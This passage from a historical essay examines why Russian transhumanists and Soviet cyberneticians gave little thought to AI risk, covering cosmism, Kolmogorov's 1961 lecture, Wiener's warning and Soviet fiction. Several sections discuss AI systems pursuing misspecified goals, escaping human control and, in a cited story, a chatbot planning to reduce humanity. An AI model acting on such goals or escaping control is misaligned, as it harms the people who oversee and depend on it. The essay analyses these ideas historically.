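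Dubrovsky then adds that researchers could build such a self-organising structure without copying the brain, through work on AI and artificial life. He thought serious breakthroughs were possible soon, and that the result might be simpler, cheaper and more reliable than anything evolution has produced. This comes very close to the first premise of the argument for AI risk, and the mind he describes need not be a copy of any person's. Yet he leaves AI out of his list of threats to humanity, which includes insoluble global crises, internal conflicts, nuclear war, genetic mutations, changing conditions on Earth and dangers from space.

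He considered what a mind free of pain, disease, ageing and base drives would want, and he was optimistic because he was certain it would have "much higher" values and goals than people have now. This reason has little to do with whose mind is in the machine.

Dubrovsky's answer is weak on his own terms, because a few lines earlier he says that human biology also gives people their attachment to life, health, family and children, and to a large extent love. By his own account, then, removing the body might remove affection along with greed and aggression. He does not explain why only the good values would stay. His argument also doesn't require the mind to have once been human, so he could have used it to dismiss worries about any advanced AI.

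### One of us, but which one?

Even if every advanced machine contained a person, other people would not necessarily be safe from it. An immortalist can be sure that his own upload will share his goals, at least at first, but to everyone else the upload is a stranger with unusual powers. One reader of New Atlas complained that avatars would let evil people live longer than they should, which is a fair objection to the idea that human goals are automatically good.

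Uploads also differ from people in ways that affect their goals. Bostrom pointed out to the Moscow congress that a person on a computer could have backup copies, which he saw as an advantage because they protect against accidents. The copies could also do work, however, and their number could grow quickly. An upload that doubled its numbers every day would have more than eight billion copies after 33 days, given enough computers.

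Owners could also edit the copies. Suppose two companies each run copies of the same engineer. One leaves her unchanged, and the other removes her wish to see her family and her dislike of working all night. The edited copies get more done on each computer, so the second company can afford more computers and make more copies. After a few rounds, most of the running copies are edited. Nobody had to build a hostile machine for this to happen, and the companies may still believe they are in charge, but a mind's human origin is no longer a good guide to what it wants.

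Valeria Pride worried that an unpaid server bill could kill an AI copy. Because the copy would depend on whoever pays for the server, that person would also have power over what it does.

The psychologist Alexander Poddiakov argued in *Is the Mind Copyable?* (2013) that a copied mind will change even if nobody edits it, because it has to run to remain a mind, and a running copy diverges from the original. The Moscow philosopher Vadim Vasiliev raises a more basic objection in *Human Consciousness and Its Carriers* (2021). He holds that being the same person over time depends on having the same brain. By that test, Avatar B might preserve someone, while Avatar C would create a new being with a dead person's memories.

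### Critics and believers

If Russians worried little about AI because they saw machines as future bodies, those who rejected that idea should have worried more. The philosopher Andrei Voronin rejected it completely, writing in *Time and Eternity in the Project "Russia 2045"* (2015) that the promised immortality would go to an avatar, a robot or a computer model, anything except the person. He therefore believed that the project would create many capable machines that were not people in new bodies, which is part of the argument for AI risk.

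Voronin feared that irresponsible businesses would sell immortality as they sell violent computer games, and he wanted experts in the humanities to review large technical projects. He thought the inhuman side of technology only brings out the inhumanity of people. As one critic from outside the movement, he cannot settle the matter, but his example shows that someone could drop the idea of the machine as a body and still believe that all the danger comes from the people who make and sell it.

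The comparison with believers abroad is stronger evidence against the explanation, because people there who looked forward to uploading could apparently be either worried or cheerful about AI. Bostrom told the congress that the digital route to a very long life was more likely in the long run than the biological one, but since 2002 he had also warned that a badly programmed superintelligence could wipe out humanity. Sandberg spoke about modelling the brain and also studied catastrophic risks. Other Western enthusiasts were much more cheerful, among them Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in *Dualism Through Reductionism* (1986) called his proposals "highly desirable" possibilities.

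The Australian philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Mind Uploading* (2014) that people will probably have to give up their biological core to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems. He presents uploading as a way to keep up with machines that are already powerful, which gives a reason to consider machines both as future bodies and as possible rivals. Another Western piece, Fight Aging!'s *Considering Cybernetic Immortality*, calls the popularity of mind copying "something of an existential threat", but mainly out of fear that it would draw support away from research on rejuvenating the body.

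The idea of machines as future bodies probably affected what Russian transhumanists worked on. They planned to put a person into every machine, so they argued about personal identity, life support and brain interfaces, and had little reason to ask anyone to study machines without a person inside. This could partly explain why AI risk is missing from the roadmaps. It does not explain the confidence of Dubrovsky, who considered an artificial mind that was not copied from a human and expected it to be better than us. His confidence came from a belief about where good values come from, which he could have held without wanting to upload anyone.

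## Cosmist faith in common progress

David Dubrovsky was certain that a mind without a human body would have higher values than people do, but he gave no good argument for this. Cosmism could supply one. Its founders thought that reason improves whatever it controls, so anyone who absorbed their books might expect a machine that reasons better than people to be kinder too. Such a reader would be unlikely to accept the third premise of the argument for AI risk, that the goals of a very capable machine may not match ours.

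### The common task

Nikolai Fedorov wrote in an age of drought and mass hunger, and Chepurin and Dubilet connect the famines with his wish to study nature as a "death-bearing force". He thought nature was blind rather than wicked. Rain fails and bodies wear out regardless of what people need. In a passage reproduced in the Christian Transhumanist Association's *Nikolai Fedorov (1829-1903)*, he writes that nature has no purposes and people have to introduce them.

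His remedy was the "regulation of nature". According to Semenova (2005), in *Fëdorov, Nikolai Fëdorovich*, people would prevent floods, droughts and earthquakes, then control the climate, then processes beyond the Earth, then death. Finally, they would bring back everyone who had ever died. *Uncommon Tasks*, an essay by Jonathan Ratcliffe in The Latecomer, mentions planned energy towers in the Pamir Mountains that would control the weather and let people steer the planet like a ship. According to Siddiqi (2016), in *Tsiolkovskii and the Invention of Russian Cosmism*, people would travel into space to recover the scattered particles of the dead and to find somewhere for the revived generations to live.

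Russian has two words for resurrection, and Medzibrodszky considers the difference crucial for Fedorov. *Voskresenie* is something that happens to the dead, while *voskreshenie* is something that others do for them. Fedorov wanted the second kind. In *The Question of Brotherhood* he treats resurrection as a duty that sons owe their fathers rather than as a doctrine. He hoped this would end the quarrel between believers and doubters, since people argue less about duties than about dogmas.

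Fedorov held that everyone was obliged to help raise the dead, and that only returning life to all of the dead could unite all the living. He ruled out private escape from death. In the extracts in the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Non-Mormons on Transfiguration and Resurrection*, he writes that the living cannot become immortal unless they also raise the dead. A cryonics firm, by contrast, serves only its clients. Fedorov's plan is also rather alarming, because nobody could decline to take part. Siddiqi notes that one can read the common task as totalitarian, and New Lines Magazine's *The Russian Ascetic Who Reached for Immortality* reports that Fedorov thought only an Orthodox autocrat could lead it.

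Fedorov did not much admire the science of his day. He complained that it had once served theology and now served trade, and that scientists collected stuffed animals and dried plants in museums and mistook the collection for the goal. He considered people fatalists if they thought science should identify diseases but not treat them.

### Tsiolkovsky's perfect universe

Fedorov attached conditions to his hopes for reason, but the rocket theorist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky attached hardly any to his. In his booklet *The Future of Earth and Humanity* (1928), he tries to show that reason will prevail by counting inhabited worlds. He assumes a thousand planets for each sun, a billion suns in the Milky Way, and a million galaxies in the known universe, which makes 10<sup>18</sup> planets. If one planet in a thousand has life, there are 10<sup>15</sup> inhabited worlds, more than 500,000 for every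 person then alive.

He then argues that very few planets are as young as the Earth, perhaps one in a billion, just as very few people at any moment are one second old. The rest have had plenty of time to develop, so almost the whole universe must already have reached perfection, and the Earth will follow.

Tsiolkovsky's argument is circular. He says that people can judge the fate of other planets only from the likely fate of the Earth, but a page later he uses the perfected planets to predict the Earth's future. He also assumes that old civilisations survive. If most of them destroyed themselves soon after learning how, the same count would imply a universe of old, empty planets, and the Earth's youth would be a reason to worry.

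Tsiolkovsky's idea of perfection is more troubling than the arithmetic. He believed that every atom is alive and can be happy or miserable depending on the creature it belongs to. Death mattered little to him, because the atoms go on to other lives, but he thought atoms suffer in imperfect creatures and that advanced beings therefore had a duty to eliminate such creatures. In the booklet, ten million volunteers advance through the tropics on a front 1,000 kilometres long, destroying all plant and animal life ahead of them and planting crops behind. Each day they clear enough land for 100,000 settlers. He applied the principle to people too. Siddiqi quotes a 1918 text in which Tsiolkovsky says that the good of the atoms requires the extinction of "the lowest races of humanity".

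Tsiolkovsky here describes perfected humans who wipe out inferior beings for what they consider excellent moral reasons. People who worry about AI risk fear that a machine would do much the same. Tsiolkovsky wasn't afraid, because he imagined his own descendants as the ones wiping out others. Valentin Turchin and Cliff Joslyn also sided with the superior minds in 1989, when they dismissed most of humanity as "plankton". Believing that reason and goodness grow together therefore doesn't imply that less rational beings are safe.

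### Extinction from nature and from people

The cosmists did think about extinction. Tsiolkovsky wanted people to leave the Earth because of overpopulation, geological and cosmic dangers, and the eventual death of the Sun. His answer to each was more technology, which was sensible enough, since caution can't protect people from the death of the Sun.

Fedorov saw a wider danger, warning that a civilisation that exploits nature without restoring it brings about its own end. He complained that armies seized on every invention. George Young, a historian of the cosmists quoted in New Lines Magazine, reads him as saying that technology pursued apart from morality could end only in disaster. Semenova adds that he treated the catastrophe in the Book of Revelation as a conditional threat and believed the world would end well if people changed course. Apart from its theology, this attitude is close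 to that of someone who works on existential risk.

He still recognized only two kinds of danger: blind nature, which people should regulate, and discord among people, which they should overcome by remembering that they are brothers. A superintelligent machine with its own goals fits neither description, since it is neither blind nor an estranged relative. Someone who had learned to look for danger where reason was missing would have no obvious way to classify a danger that comes from too much reason.

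Fedorov himself died in 1903 and can't be faulted for not worrying about AI risk. He also wasn't much interested in machines. He criticised technical progress that improved mechanisms but left human beings as frail as before. He hoped instead for an "organic" progress in which people would fly without aircraft and build their own tissues from sunlight and simple materials. An engineer who took this seriously would want to improve people rather than build a separate mind, much as Danila Medvedev proposed in 2025.

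Fedorov's habit of putting control before understanding does work against caution. He wrote that people would not discover what force moves the Earth until they could control it. Engineering often works this way, and with irrigation or weather balloons it does little harm, because people can try again after a failure. But the fourth premise of the argument for AI risk is that people may lose control of AI and never regain it. A reader who had picked up Fedorov's habit would be inclined to build the AI first and find out afterwards whether it could be controlled.

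### The dead and the unborn

Longtermists, who hold a recent view in moral philosophy, also ask people to work for those who are not alive. They believe that future people matter as much as present ones, that there may be a vast number of them, and that what we do now can predictably affect their lives. Ratcliffe compares longtermism with cosmism, using William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. MacAskill fears "value lock-in", in which one set of values dominates for an extremely long time. He puts the chance of this at above 80% eventually and above 10% this century, and names AI as a possible cause. He would like humanity to spend centuries on a "long reflection" before doing anything irreversible, such as settling the stars.

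Fedorov wanted people to leave for the stars as soon as they could. Ratcliffe explains that MacAskill would wait, for fear of taking the wrong values along. Ratcliffe suspects, plausibly, that MacAskill would see Fedorov's common task as the kind of thing to avoid locking in. He also points out that MacAskill's duty is to the future, while Fedorov's is to the past.

The comparison comes from a single author, Ratcliffe, who is arguing for his own position. He is a scholar of Mongolian epic literature who calls himself a virtue ethicist, and he ends by challenging longtermists to rip out their "utilitarian wiring". He is not trying to explain who worries about AI, but his contrast suggests a plausible explanation. People who count the unborn become cautious because they see extinction as an enormous loss, and counting the dead does not have this effect.

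I think many readers would accept that too quickly.

Fedorov's followers want the living to resurrect the dead, so human extinction would make their central goal impossible. Resurrecting the dead is also less urgent than extending the lives of people who are getting old, because it can be done later.

Suppose a safety programme would delay by 50 years the technologies that all these people want, and lower the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. About 60 million people die each year, so about three billion would die during the delay. Ratcliffe cites an estimate that 117 billion people have ever lived.

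| View | Whom it counts | Cost of the delay | Average gain from the lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immortalism | The eight billion people now alive | About three billion deaths | 80 million lives |
| The common task | Everyone who has ever lived | Nothing permanent, since those who die waiting come back with the rest | About 1.2 billion people raised |
| Longtermism | Everyone who may ever live | 50 years out of a very long future | One per cent of a possibly enormous number |

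The figures are crude, but they imply that the immortalist should reject the programme and that the longtermist and the follower of Fedorov should accept it. Nick Bostrom made the longtermist calculation in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), before the term "longtermism" existed, and concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than ten million years. A consistent follower of Fedorov ought to be nearly as patient. If Russian transhumanists were in a hurry, it was because they did not want to die themselves, which is the part of their outlook that Fedorov would have liked least.

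### Nazaretyan's balance

In at least one Russian theory, growing power is itself the threat. Akop Nazaretyan (1948–2019), a Moscow psychologist who wrote about the history of the universe and humanity as a single process, called this theory the law of techno-humanitarian balance. Under this law, the more powerful a society's tools and weapons are, the better its cultural restraints on aggression must be for it to survive.

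*Power and Wisdom* (2003) distinguishes two kinds of stability. External stability is a society's ability to withstand droughts, epidemics and other external shocks, and it rises with technology. Internal stability is its ability to avoid destroying itself, which the paper expresses as the ratio f(R)/g(T), where R is the quality of a culture's restraints and T is the power of its technology. If T grows and R does not, the society can better withstand natural threats but is more likely to destroy itself. Tsiolkovsky had in effect noticed only external stability.

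In Nazaretyan's account, a crisis begins when a society acquires a powerful new tool that its old restraints are not enough to control. People feel that they can do anything, and they use the tool against their neighbours or the land until disaster follows. Many societies collapse, while others survive by developing new restraints in time. He thought this was why people have not become proportionally more murderous as their weapons improved. One of his examples is a group of highland hunters in Vietnam who obtained American carbines during the war and within a few years had killed most of the game and many members of their own group.

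Nazaretyan's theory could easily be applied to AI, since T is rising fast and one could ask what R would have to be. He did worry about the 21st century, and he used Alexander Panov's series of shrinking historical phases. Yet no research programme on controlling AI came out of his theory. A likely reason is that both of its terms describe people. T is the power people hold, and R is what keeps them from misusing it. Human self-restraint does not govern a machine with goals of its own, however wise people have become. Nazaretyan's remedies were therefore cultural. He wanted people to find meaning in life without religions and ideologies that divide the world into "us" and "them". This might well prevent a war, but an engineer could not learn from it how to give a machine the right goal.

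The law can also be taken as reassurance that a very powerful intelligence should be well restrained, since only well-restrained societies are supposed to survive long enough to become very powerful. This might hold for a civilisation that has survived many crises, but a newly built machine could acquire great power without going through the crises that are thought to produce restraint.

Nazaretyan was an academic rather than an organiser of the transhumanist movement, so his theory is poor evidence of what the movement believed. But it shows that a Russian writer interested in cosmic evolution could see rising power as a danger without becoming concerned about AI risk.

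### Who inherited what

The explanation also requires that cosmist ideas reached the transhumanists, and the evidence that they did is weaker than it looks. New Lines Magazine presents Tsiolkovsky as Fedorov's protégé, and Ratcliffe calls him a student, but Siddiqi found a much slighter connection in Tsiolkovsky's handwritten autobiography. The published version says that Tsiolkovsky "met" Fedorov in a Moscow library as a teenager, while the handwritten draft says only that he noticed him and strongly implies that they never spoke. Tsiolkovsky credited Jules Verne with giving him the idea of space travel. Siddiqi also found no evidence that any of the leading space enthusiasts of the 1920s drew on Fedorov, whose main work had appeared in an edition of 480 copies, none for sale.

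Svetlana Semenova and a few colleagues, who began to promote Fedorov in the late 1970s, largely created the idea of cosmism as a single tradition. Her encyclopedia entry on him is therefore an advocate's account. But an invented tradition can still influence people. Someone who was 20 in 1995 could have read that Russian cosmism was a school of great thinkers and believed it, even if those thinkers had not known of one another. Siddiqi says that the revived cosmism became intertwined with transhumanism.

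Krasnikov tried to measure what transhumanism inherited from cosmism by comparing their concepts. He used the method of the political theorist Michael Freeden, who sorts an ideology's ideas into a core that nearly all adherents share, secondary ideas that divide them, and fringe ideas that come and go. Krasnikov's cosmist core consists of unfinished evolution, the control of evolution, immortality and an ideal future world. His transhumanist core consists of controlled evolution, radical life extension, humanism and "extropy", meaning confidence in continual technical and social progress. The sharpest difference he finds is that cosmists imagine a finished paradise, whereas transhumanists expect society to keep changing. He concludes that the later, largely Soviet, scientific branch of cosmism helped to form transhumanism, and that the religious branch was a dead end.

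Krasnikov's study covers Western transhumanists, including Max More, Bostrom, James Hughes and David Pearce, so it cannot show what the Russian movement took from cosmism. It does cast doubt on the idea that cosmist optimism kept Russians calm about AI, because faith in progress is also central to the Western movement, and the first organisations on AI risk came from that movement.

Evidence that cosmism directly influenced transhumanists abroad adds to the difficulty, because the more cosmism there is in California, the less it can explain a difference between California and Moscow. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2025), reviewing *Lenin Walked on the Moon*, summarises Michel Eltchaninoff's evidence that cosmism survives in Silicon Valley: Elon Musk has quoted Tsiolkovsky, Ray Kurzweil and More refer to cosmism, and the transhumanist Giulio Prisco acknowledges a debt to it. Ben Goertzel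 has also written a cosmist manifesto. Krasnikov, by contrast, found no mention of cosmism in the best-known transhumanist texts, and Coeckelbergh thinks that Eltchaninoff's material on the West, which fills a single chapter, is underdeveloped. A quotation from Tsiolkovsky is also weak evidence of influence.

### Cosmism against transhumanism

Some of cosmism's most vocal admirers in Russia oppose transhumanism. In November 2020, the Izborsky Club devoted an issue of its journal to the contrast between the two, Faure writes in The Conversation. According to the club, transhumanists want to free the individual from human nature by joining people to machines, while cosmists want to make humanity more spiritual and take the biblical promise of resurrection literally. The club accepts technology. It calls its position "technocratic traditionalism" and admires modernisation on Stalin's model,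 led by an authoritarian state. Its president, the writer Aleksandr Prokhanov, coined the phrase "Cosmism-Leninism".

Ratcliffe and Faure disagree about how much cosmism matters in Russian politics. Ratcliffe sees no reason to think it has any influence. Faure has the better evidence, citing money from the presidential administration, a film that Prokhanov presented in parliament in 2019, and a speech by the president of the Constitutional Court that quoted a champion of cosmism. But this evidence shows only access and rhetoric, and officials who quote cosmist thinkers may never act on their ideas.

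Others have interpreted cosmism differently. Aleksandrov's *Russian cosmism and posthumanism* presents it as an alternative to futures in which artificial things replace living ones, a view that could easily lead to an argument against building artificial minds. Tumarkina (2020) links cosmism's growing popularity in the West to growing awareness of threats to the Earth and humanity. Alexey Turchin adopted Fedorov's idea of resurrecting the dead and still worried about AI.

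People who want to merge with machines, people who are horrified by the idea, and a man who expects machines to kill us have all drawn on the same cosmist books. A doctrine open to such different readings cannot by itself explain why any one group was calm about AI. The transhumanists and the Izborsky Club share both cosmism and a silence about machines with goals of their own. But they also share a country where engineers had spent decades discussing thinking machines as instruments of Soviet planning, and both groups could have learned to see machines that way without Fedorov.

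## Soviet writing on thinking machines

If Russian transhumanists trusted machines because Soviet science had taught them to, Soviet publications should describe computers as instruments that planners would continue to control. Most publications from about 1950 to 1990 did. But the exceptions include work by the country's most famous mathematician, and the transhumanists later needed his view rather than the majority's.

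### From "pseudo-science" to "machines of communism"

In January 1950, Time magazine put an American computer, the Harvard Mark III, on its cover and asked whether man could build a superman. Boris Agapov, science editor of the Soviet *Literary Gazette*, answered that May with a scornful article, according to Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (2015). Attacks on cybernetics soon followed. Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009) quotes critics who called it "a modish pseudo-science". They accused its supporters of wanting to replace striking workers with obedient machines, and soldiers who had a conscience with "indifferent metallic monsters". These critics thought machines could threaten people, but they saw the threat as coming from the capitalists and generals who would own them.

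The Soviet state wanted computers anyway, above all for its military, so scientists had good reason to present the computer as a neutral calculating device. Gerovitch's *'Mathematical Machines' of the Cold War* describes how some drew a sharp line between ideology and the "objective" content of science. A scientist who wrote in 1953 that the computer was only a tool may have believed it, or may have said so to protect a laboratory.

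Soviet attitudes to cybernetics became more favourable after Stalin's death. In 1955 the mathematicians Sergei Sobolev, Anatoly Kitov and Aleksei Lyapunov published an article that Flores (2022), in *Soviet Cybernetics*, calls the first positive coverage of the field in the Soviet scientific press. By October 1961 the Communist Party's new programme listed cybernetics among the sciences that would help to build communism, and newspapers were calling computers "machines of communism". Aksel Berg, an admiral and radio engineer who chaired the Academy of Sciences' council on cybernetics, promised in 1962 that computers would "solve the problem of continuous optimal planning and control".

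The planners described the economy as a huge set of feedback loops, in which information about the results of one decision is used to correct the next. Under their scheme, regional computer centres would collect and process economic data and send them to the planners, and a national network would join the centres into a single automated system. Officials whose power depended on making these decisions themselves reviewed and reorganised the plan until it stopped. Computers were also scarce. The Moscow institute set up in 1963 to develop the scheme received its first one in 1967, a slow machine that it had to install in a local high school, and according to Baltic Worlds, Lithuania had nine computers in 1968. Gerovitch argues in *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak* that cybernetics had become a shallow fashion by the end of the 1960s.

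An economist who had waited four years for one slow computer had little reason to fear that it would take over, so the shortage of computers explains some of the lack of concern more simply than faith in planning does.

Americans thought about computers in much the same way as Soviet writers did, as instruments of whoever owned them. In October 1962 the historian Arthur Schlesinger, then an adviser to President Kennedy, warned that the Soviet commitment to cybernetics would bring a "tremendous advantage", and that if America went on neglecting the field, "we are finished". He feared a Soviet Union with better machines, and it did not occur to him to fear the machines themselves.

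### Kolmogorov's lecture

On 6 April 1961 Andrey Kolmogorov, who had given probability theory its modern foundations, delivered a public lecture at Moscow State University, "Automata and Life", originally planned for the mathematics faculty. The written version appears in *Cybernetics Expected and Cybernetics Unexpected*, edited by Berg, Kol'man and Pekelis (1968). Kolmogorov proposed to define thinking by what a system can do. On his definition, a system thinks if people can sensibly discuss problems of science or literature with it, a test that today's language models would pass. He saw nothing in principle to stop engineers from building a thinking being in this sense.

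Kolmogorov answered two common objections to the idea that machines could think. One came from mathematical logic. Any sufficiently rich formal system contains meaningful questions that it cannot answer, so some people concluded that only humans could find the answers. Kolmogorov replied that no human being can answer every question or calculate forever either, so by the same standard people do not think.

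The other objection was that the brain has too many cells for anyone to copy. Kolmogorov believed that conscious thought handles surprisingly little information. A slalom skier, he said, processes more information in 10 seconds than a mathematician does in 40 seconds of hard work. A model of conscious thought might therefore need far fewer parts than a model of the whole brain.

That amounts to the first premise of the argument for AI risk, that machines can surpass or at least equal us. Kolmogorov also went some way towards the second and third. Cybernetics was usually defined as the study of systems that somebody had given a purpose. He found this too narrow, because evolution produces purposeful systems that nobody designed, and their purposes change over time. He asked who sets such a system's purpose, if not the system itself. He also made fun of the novelist Ivan Yefremov's idea that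 all highly developed beings must resemble one another, down to the two eyes and the nose. He thought an intelligent being might look like mould spread over a rock, and people might find its ideals alien.

He even brought up a story by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem about a machine that wants to control humanity. He called it interesting and witty, then immediately complained that other writers had too little imagination about what aliens look like.

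Near the end, Kolmogorov dismissed as a "silly and senseless fear" some people's dislike of the idea that science might describe a person completely, "encode" him and send him somewhere else by telegraph. He thought they should be delighted that human beings could make anything so complex. The passage is about mind uploading, so it isn't evidence that he dismissed AI risk. Dmitry Itskov set a date for mind uploading half a century later.

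He stopped short of asking who would control such a machine, probably because he thought it was a long way off. Kirtchik's *The Soviet scientific programme on AI* quotes him as saying of thinking machines, "In practice, I am a big sceptic." He had no patience with programs that "composed" music by stitching together fragments of existing songs.

Kolmogorov also had to defend the more basic claim that thinking machines were possible at all. In a letter to Berg later in 1961, he said that he expected his theses to cause great disputes, and that a popular summary of the lecture was already causing unease before publication. He had agreed with the magazine's editors that they would listen if Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy, found the summary unacceptable. The magazine published it that October and November, so the authorities evidently tolerated the idea. But adding that such machines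 might be dangerous would not have helped his case.

### "Auxiliary operations"

Most of Kolmogorov's colleagues disagreed with him. Berg wrote in 1962 that machines do not think and never will, because only living nerve cells joined into a human brain can think. The philosopher Ernest Kol'man replied to Kolmogorov directly, writing that automata "will always be only derivatives of man" and that all machines carry out "auxiliary operations" for purposes that people have set. He took the phrase "auxiliary operations" from an encyclopaedia article that Kolmogorov had written a few years earlier.

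In their foreword, Berg and colleagues argued that a cybernetic device acts only because a person has built a definite purpose into its program. They held that this remains true even if the machine writes its own programs, refuses a badly stated problem, reproduces, or builds improved versions of itself.

This is the most direct Soviet answer to the second premise, but it is weak because it assumes that people endorse any purpose that came from them. Soviet planners had every reason to know otherwise. In 1959 Nikita Khrushchev complained that factories were making chandeliers as heavy as they could because the plan measured output in tonnes. Nobody in Moscow wanted heavy chandeliers, but the factories were pursuing exactly the goal that people had given them, and a machine could do the same with more skill. Yet the cyberneticians offered the computer as the solution to bad planning, and most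 seem not to have considered that it might also pursue badly chosen targets.

The foreword also quotes Marx's remark that mankind only sets itself problems it can solve. The editors used it to explain why nobody could yet say how to build a thinking being. A reader who applied the remark to controlling such beings might decide to put off that problem until they existed, which would be too late if the fourth premise is right.

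The philosopher Evald Ilyenkov made the deeper objection that it was a mistake to look for thought inside a brain at all, because people learn to think by taking part in what others do and have done for generations. In his view, a machine outside this shared life could only imitate the results. In 1966 he and two co-authors wrote that Western engineers were confused about "man and machine" because they could not see it as "a problem of the relationship between man and man".

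This comes close to the claim that machines threaten people only under capitalism. On this view, when a machine ruins a worker, its owner is using the machine to ruin the worker, so a society without such owners has little to fear from machines. The argument works for an automatic loom, but for AI only if Ilyenkov was also right that a machine cannot act on its own.

Language models learn from what millions of people have written, so they take in much of the collective activity that Ilyenkov said machines lacked. The semiotician Yury Lotman agreed with him that intelligence belongs to culture more than to individuals, and suggested in 1977 that a theory of artificial intelligence should start from culture. On that view, a machine trained on human culture might think.

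Kirtchik finds the same two arguments "in countless" Soviet writings: machines cannot create anything new, and thinking is social. She also shows that the cyberneticians largely shared these arguments with the orthodox Marxists who had attacked cybernetics, so political pressure is not enough to explain them. Anatoly Dneprov, an engineer who wrote science fiction, made the case against thinking machines in his story "Game" (1961). In the story, 1,400 young mathematicians stand in a stadium and pass ones and zeros to each other by fixed rules for several hours. Afterwards they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese. The organiser concludes that since none of them knew what they were doing, a computer that translates doesn't know either. The American philosopher John Searle became famous for a very similar argument in 1980.

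### A chess match between programmers

Whether a machine can be said to "think" matters less to AI risk than one might conclude from these debates, because a machine can win without thinking, as Soviet chess programs did.

Germogen Pospelov, a retired air force general, did more than anyone to establish AI as a field in the Soviet Union. Kirtchik reports that in 1986 Pospelov told the Academy that artificial intelligence, taken literally, "does not exist and will not exist", while asking the Academy to support the subject. A year earlier he had written that a chess tournament against a computer is really a tournament against the programmers. But programmers usually lose to the strong chess programs they write. The programs contain their knowledge, but also find moves the programmers would never have found.

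A Moscow team wrote Kaissa, which became world champion among chess programs. Members of the Academy's AI programme generally classed it as operations research because it searched through huge numbers of moves and did not reason like a person. They had more sympathy for Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world chess champion and electrical engineer who tried for decades to program a grandmaster's way of thinking. He never produced a competitive player, though he proposed using the method to schedule repairs at power stations and later to plan the national economy. Programs that relied on fast search kept improving, and one beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

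The Soviet school defined intelligence as something human, so whatever a machine did better than people stopped counting as intelligence. This made it almost impossible for a machine to surpass people. Western researchers have often changed their definitions of intelligence in the same way, but in the Soviet Union this was close to being the official definition of the field.

The programme's own work also treated AI as a tool for controlling other systems. Its intellectual leader, Dmitry Pospelov (not known to be related to Germogen), developed what he called situational management, which was software to help run oil fields, factories and eventually the whole economy. It used descriptions of situations that equations could not capture. Soviet AI was also a small field. Germogen Pospelov estimated that about 250 people worked in it in 1986, compared with several thousand in the United States.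 So small a group, short of computers and arguing for its budget, was unlikely to start studying how machines might get out of control.

### What Wiener warned about

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, called automatic machines both "threat and promise". He gave two warnings, and Soviet readers could welcome only one.

Wiener's first warning was that automation would devalue the human brain until a person of average ability had nothing to sell that anyone would pay for. He did not believe the free market would correct this. His view was very useful to Soviet writers because it came from an American and seemed to confirm that capitalism was the problem. But they had to overlook his belief that leaders on both sides controlled people by controlling information, and his remark that Russia had had "its Berias" as America had its McCarthys.

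The second warning is much closer to AI risk. In a 1960 article, Wiener argued that if people give a task to a machine that works too fast for them to interrupt, they should be sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want. He compared such machines to the magic in old stories, which grants a wish literally and ruins the person who made it. His argument contains the third premise and much of the fourth.

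Wiener was in Moscow that same year, and Gerovitch reproduces a photograph of him there with Lyapunov. Wiener's book *God and Golem, Inc.*, which repeats the warning, came out in Russian in 1966. So before any of the later transhumanist leaders had learned to read, the core of the argument for AI risk was available to Soviet readers in a legally published book by the field's most famous figure.

The 1968 foreword shows how a Soviet cybernetician might have answered Wiener. If every action of a machine goes back to a human purpose, the remedy is to have the right people set the purposes. Wiener's point was that even the right people can set the wrong ones. Foreign colleagues were also unlikely to raise the issue. More than a hundred Americans attended the main international AI conference in Tbilisi in 1975, and a Soviet participant complained afterwards that their papers were effective but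 narrowly practical.

### Crabs, stars and nuclear winter

Dneprov wrote the best Soviet counter-example three years before "Game". In "Crabs on the Island" (1958), an engineer named Cookling lands on a desert island to test a weapon, a small metal crab that eats metal and builds copies of itself. The copies vary slightly. When the metal runs out, they take one another apart, and the biggest survive. In the end a giant crab goes after the metal in Cookling's teeth and kills him. The crabs were built to seek metal, not to kill people, and Cookling had forgotten that he was carrying some. The story illustrates the third premise well, although Dneprov did not believe that machines could think. Readers could take it as a satire on Western arms makers, since Cookling works for one side in an arms race, but the danger it describes does not depend on which side builds the weapon.

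One story is not enough to establish a tradition. Kazan scholars Sergeev and Sergeeva (2023) sorted fictional AIs by their attitude to people, from devoted friend to open enemy. They credit the Russian poet Valery Bryusov with a 1908 depiction of a machine revolt, and they discuss a 2021 Russian story in which a chatbot calmly explains that it will need only a few thousand humans. Their examples from the years between are American, British, Czech and Polish. They were not writing a history of Soviet fiction, and "Crabs on the Island" would have fitted their scheme, so the lack of Soviet examples is better evidence of which books people remember than of what Soviet writers produced.

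Soviet children saw a gentler picture of thinking machines. In the television serial *Guest from the Future*, which millions of them watched in 1985, a kind, rather sentimental robot called Werther helps the heroes fight space pirates.

The astronomer Iosif Shklovsky looked much further ahead in *Universe, Life, Intelligence* (1962), the book that founded the Soviet search for alien civilisations, according to *SETI in Russia, USSR and the post-Soviet space* (Gindilis and Gurvits, 2019). He finished it in time for the fifth anniversary of Sputnik, with the enthusiastic support of Keldysh, who might have stopped the summary of Kolmogorov's lecture. Shklovsky suggested that biological intelligence may be only a stage, and that artificial beings could follow it, living far longer and crossing distances that would kill their makers. He accepted that machines could surpass us and saw this as natural.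 Much later, he lost his optimism and compared human intelligence to the fangs of the sabre-toothed tiger, which had grown too large for the animal's own good. Even then, he was thinking of a species destroying itself, rather than being destroyed by its machines.

Soviet scientists could study the end of civilisation in detail when they had a reason to, as they did with nuclear winter. In 1983 Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov, who worked under the mathematician Nikita Moiseev at the Academy's Computing Centre, simulated the climate after a nuclear war using a model that linked the atmosphere to the ocean. They assumed that the explosions and fires would fill the upper air with dust and soot. In their model, this blocked the sunlight and temperatures on the northern continents fell by tens of degrees. American researchers reached similar conclusions in the same year.

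Moiseev also believed in automation. In a 1984 book he promoted an "economic autopilot", with computers running the economy. He used computers to show that humanity might freeze after a nuclear war. His technocratic optimism did not stop him from taking a global catastrophe seriously, but it may have affected which catastrophes he looked for, since nuclear war required no machine with purposes of its own. The bombs already existed, people would launch them, and studying the consequences suited Soviet diplomacy.

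### Who could have passed it on?

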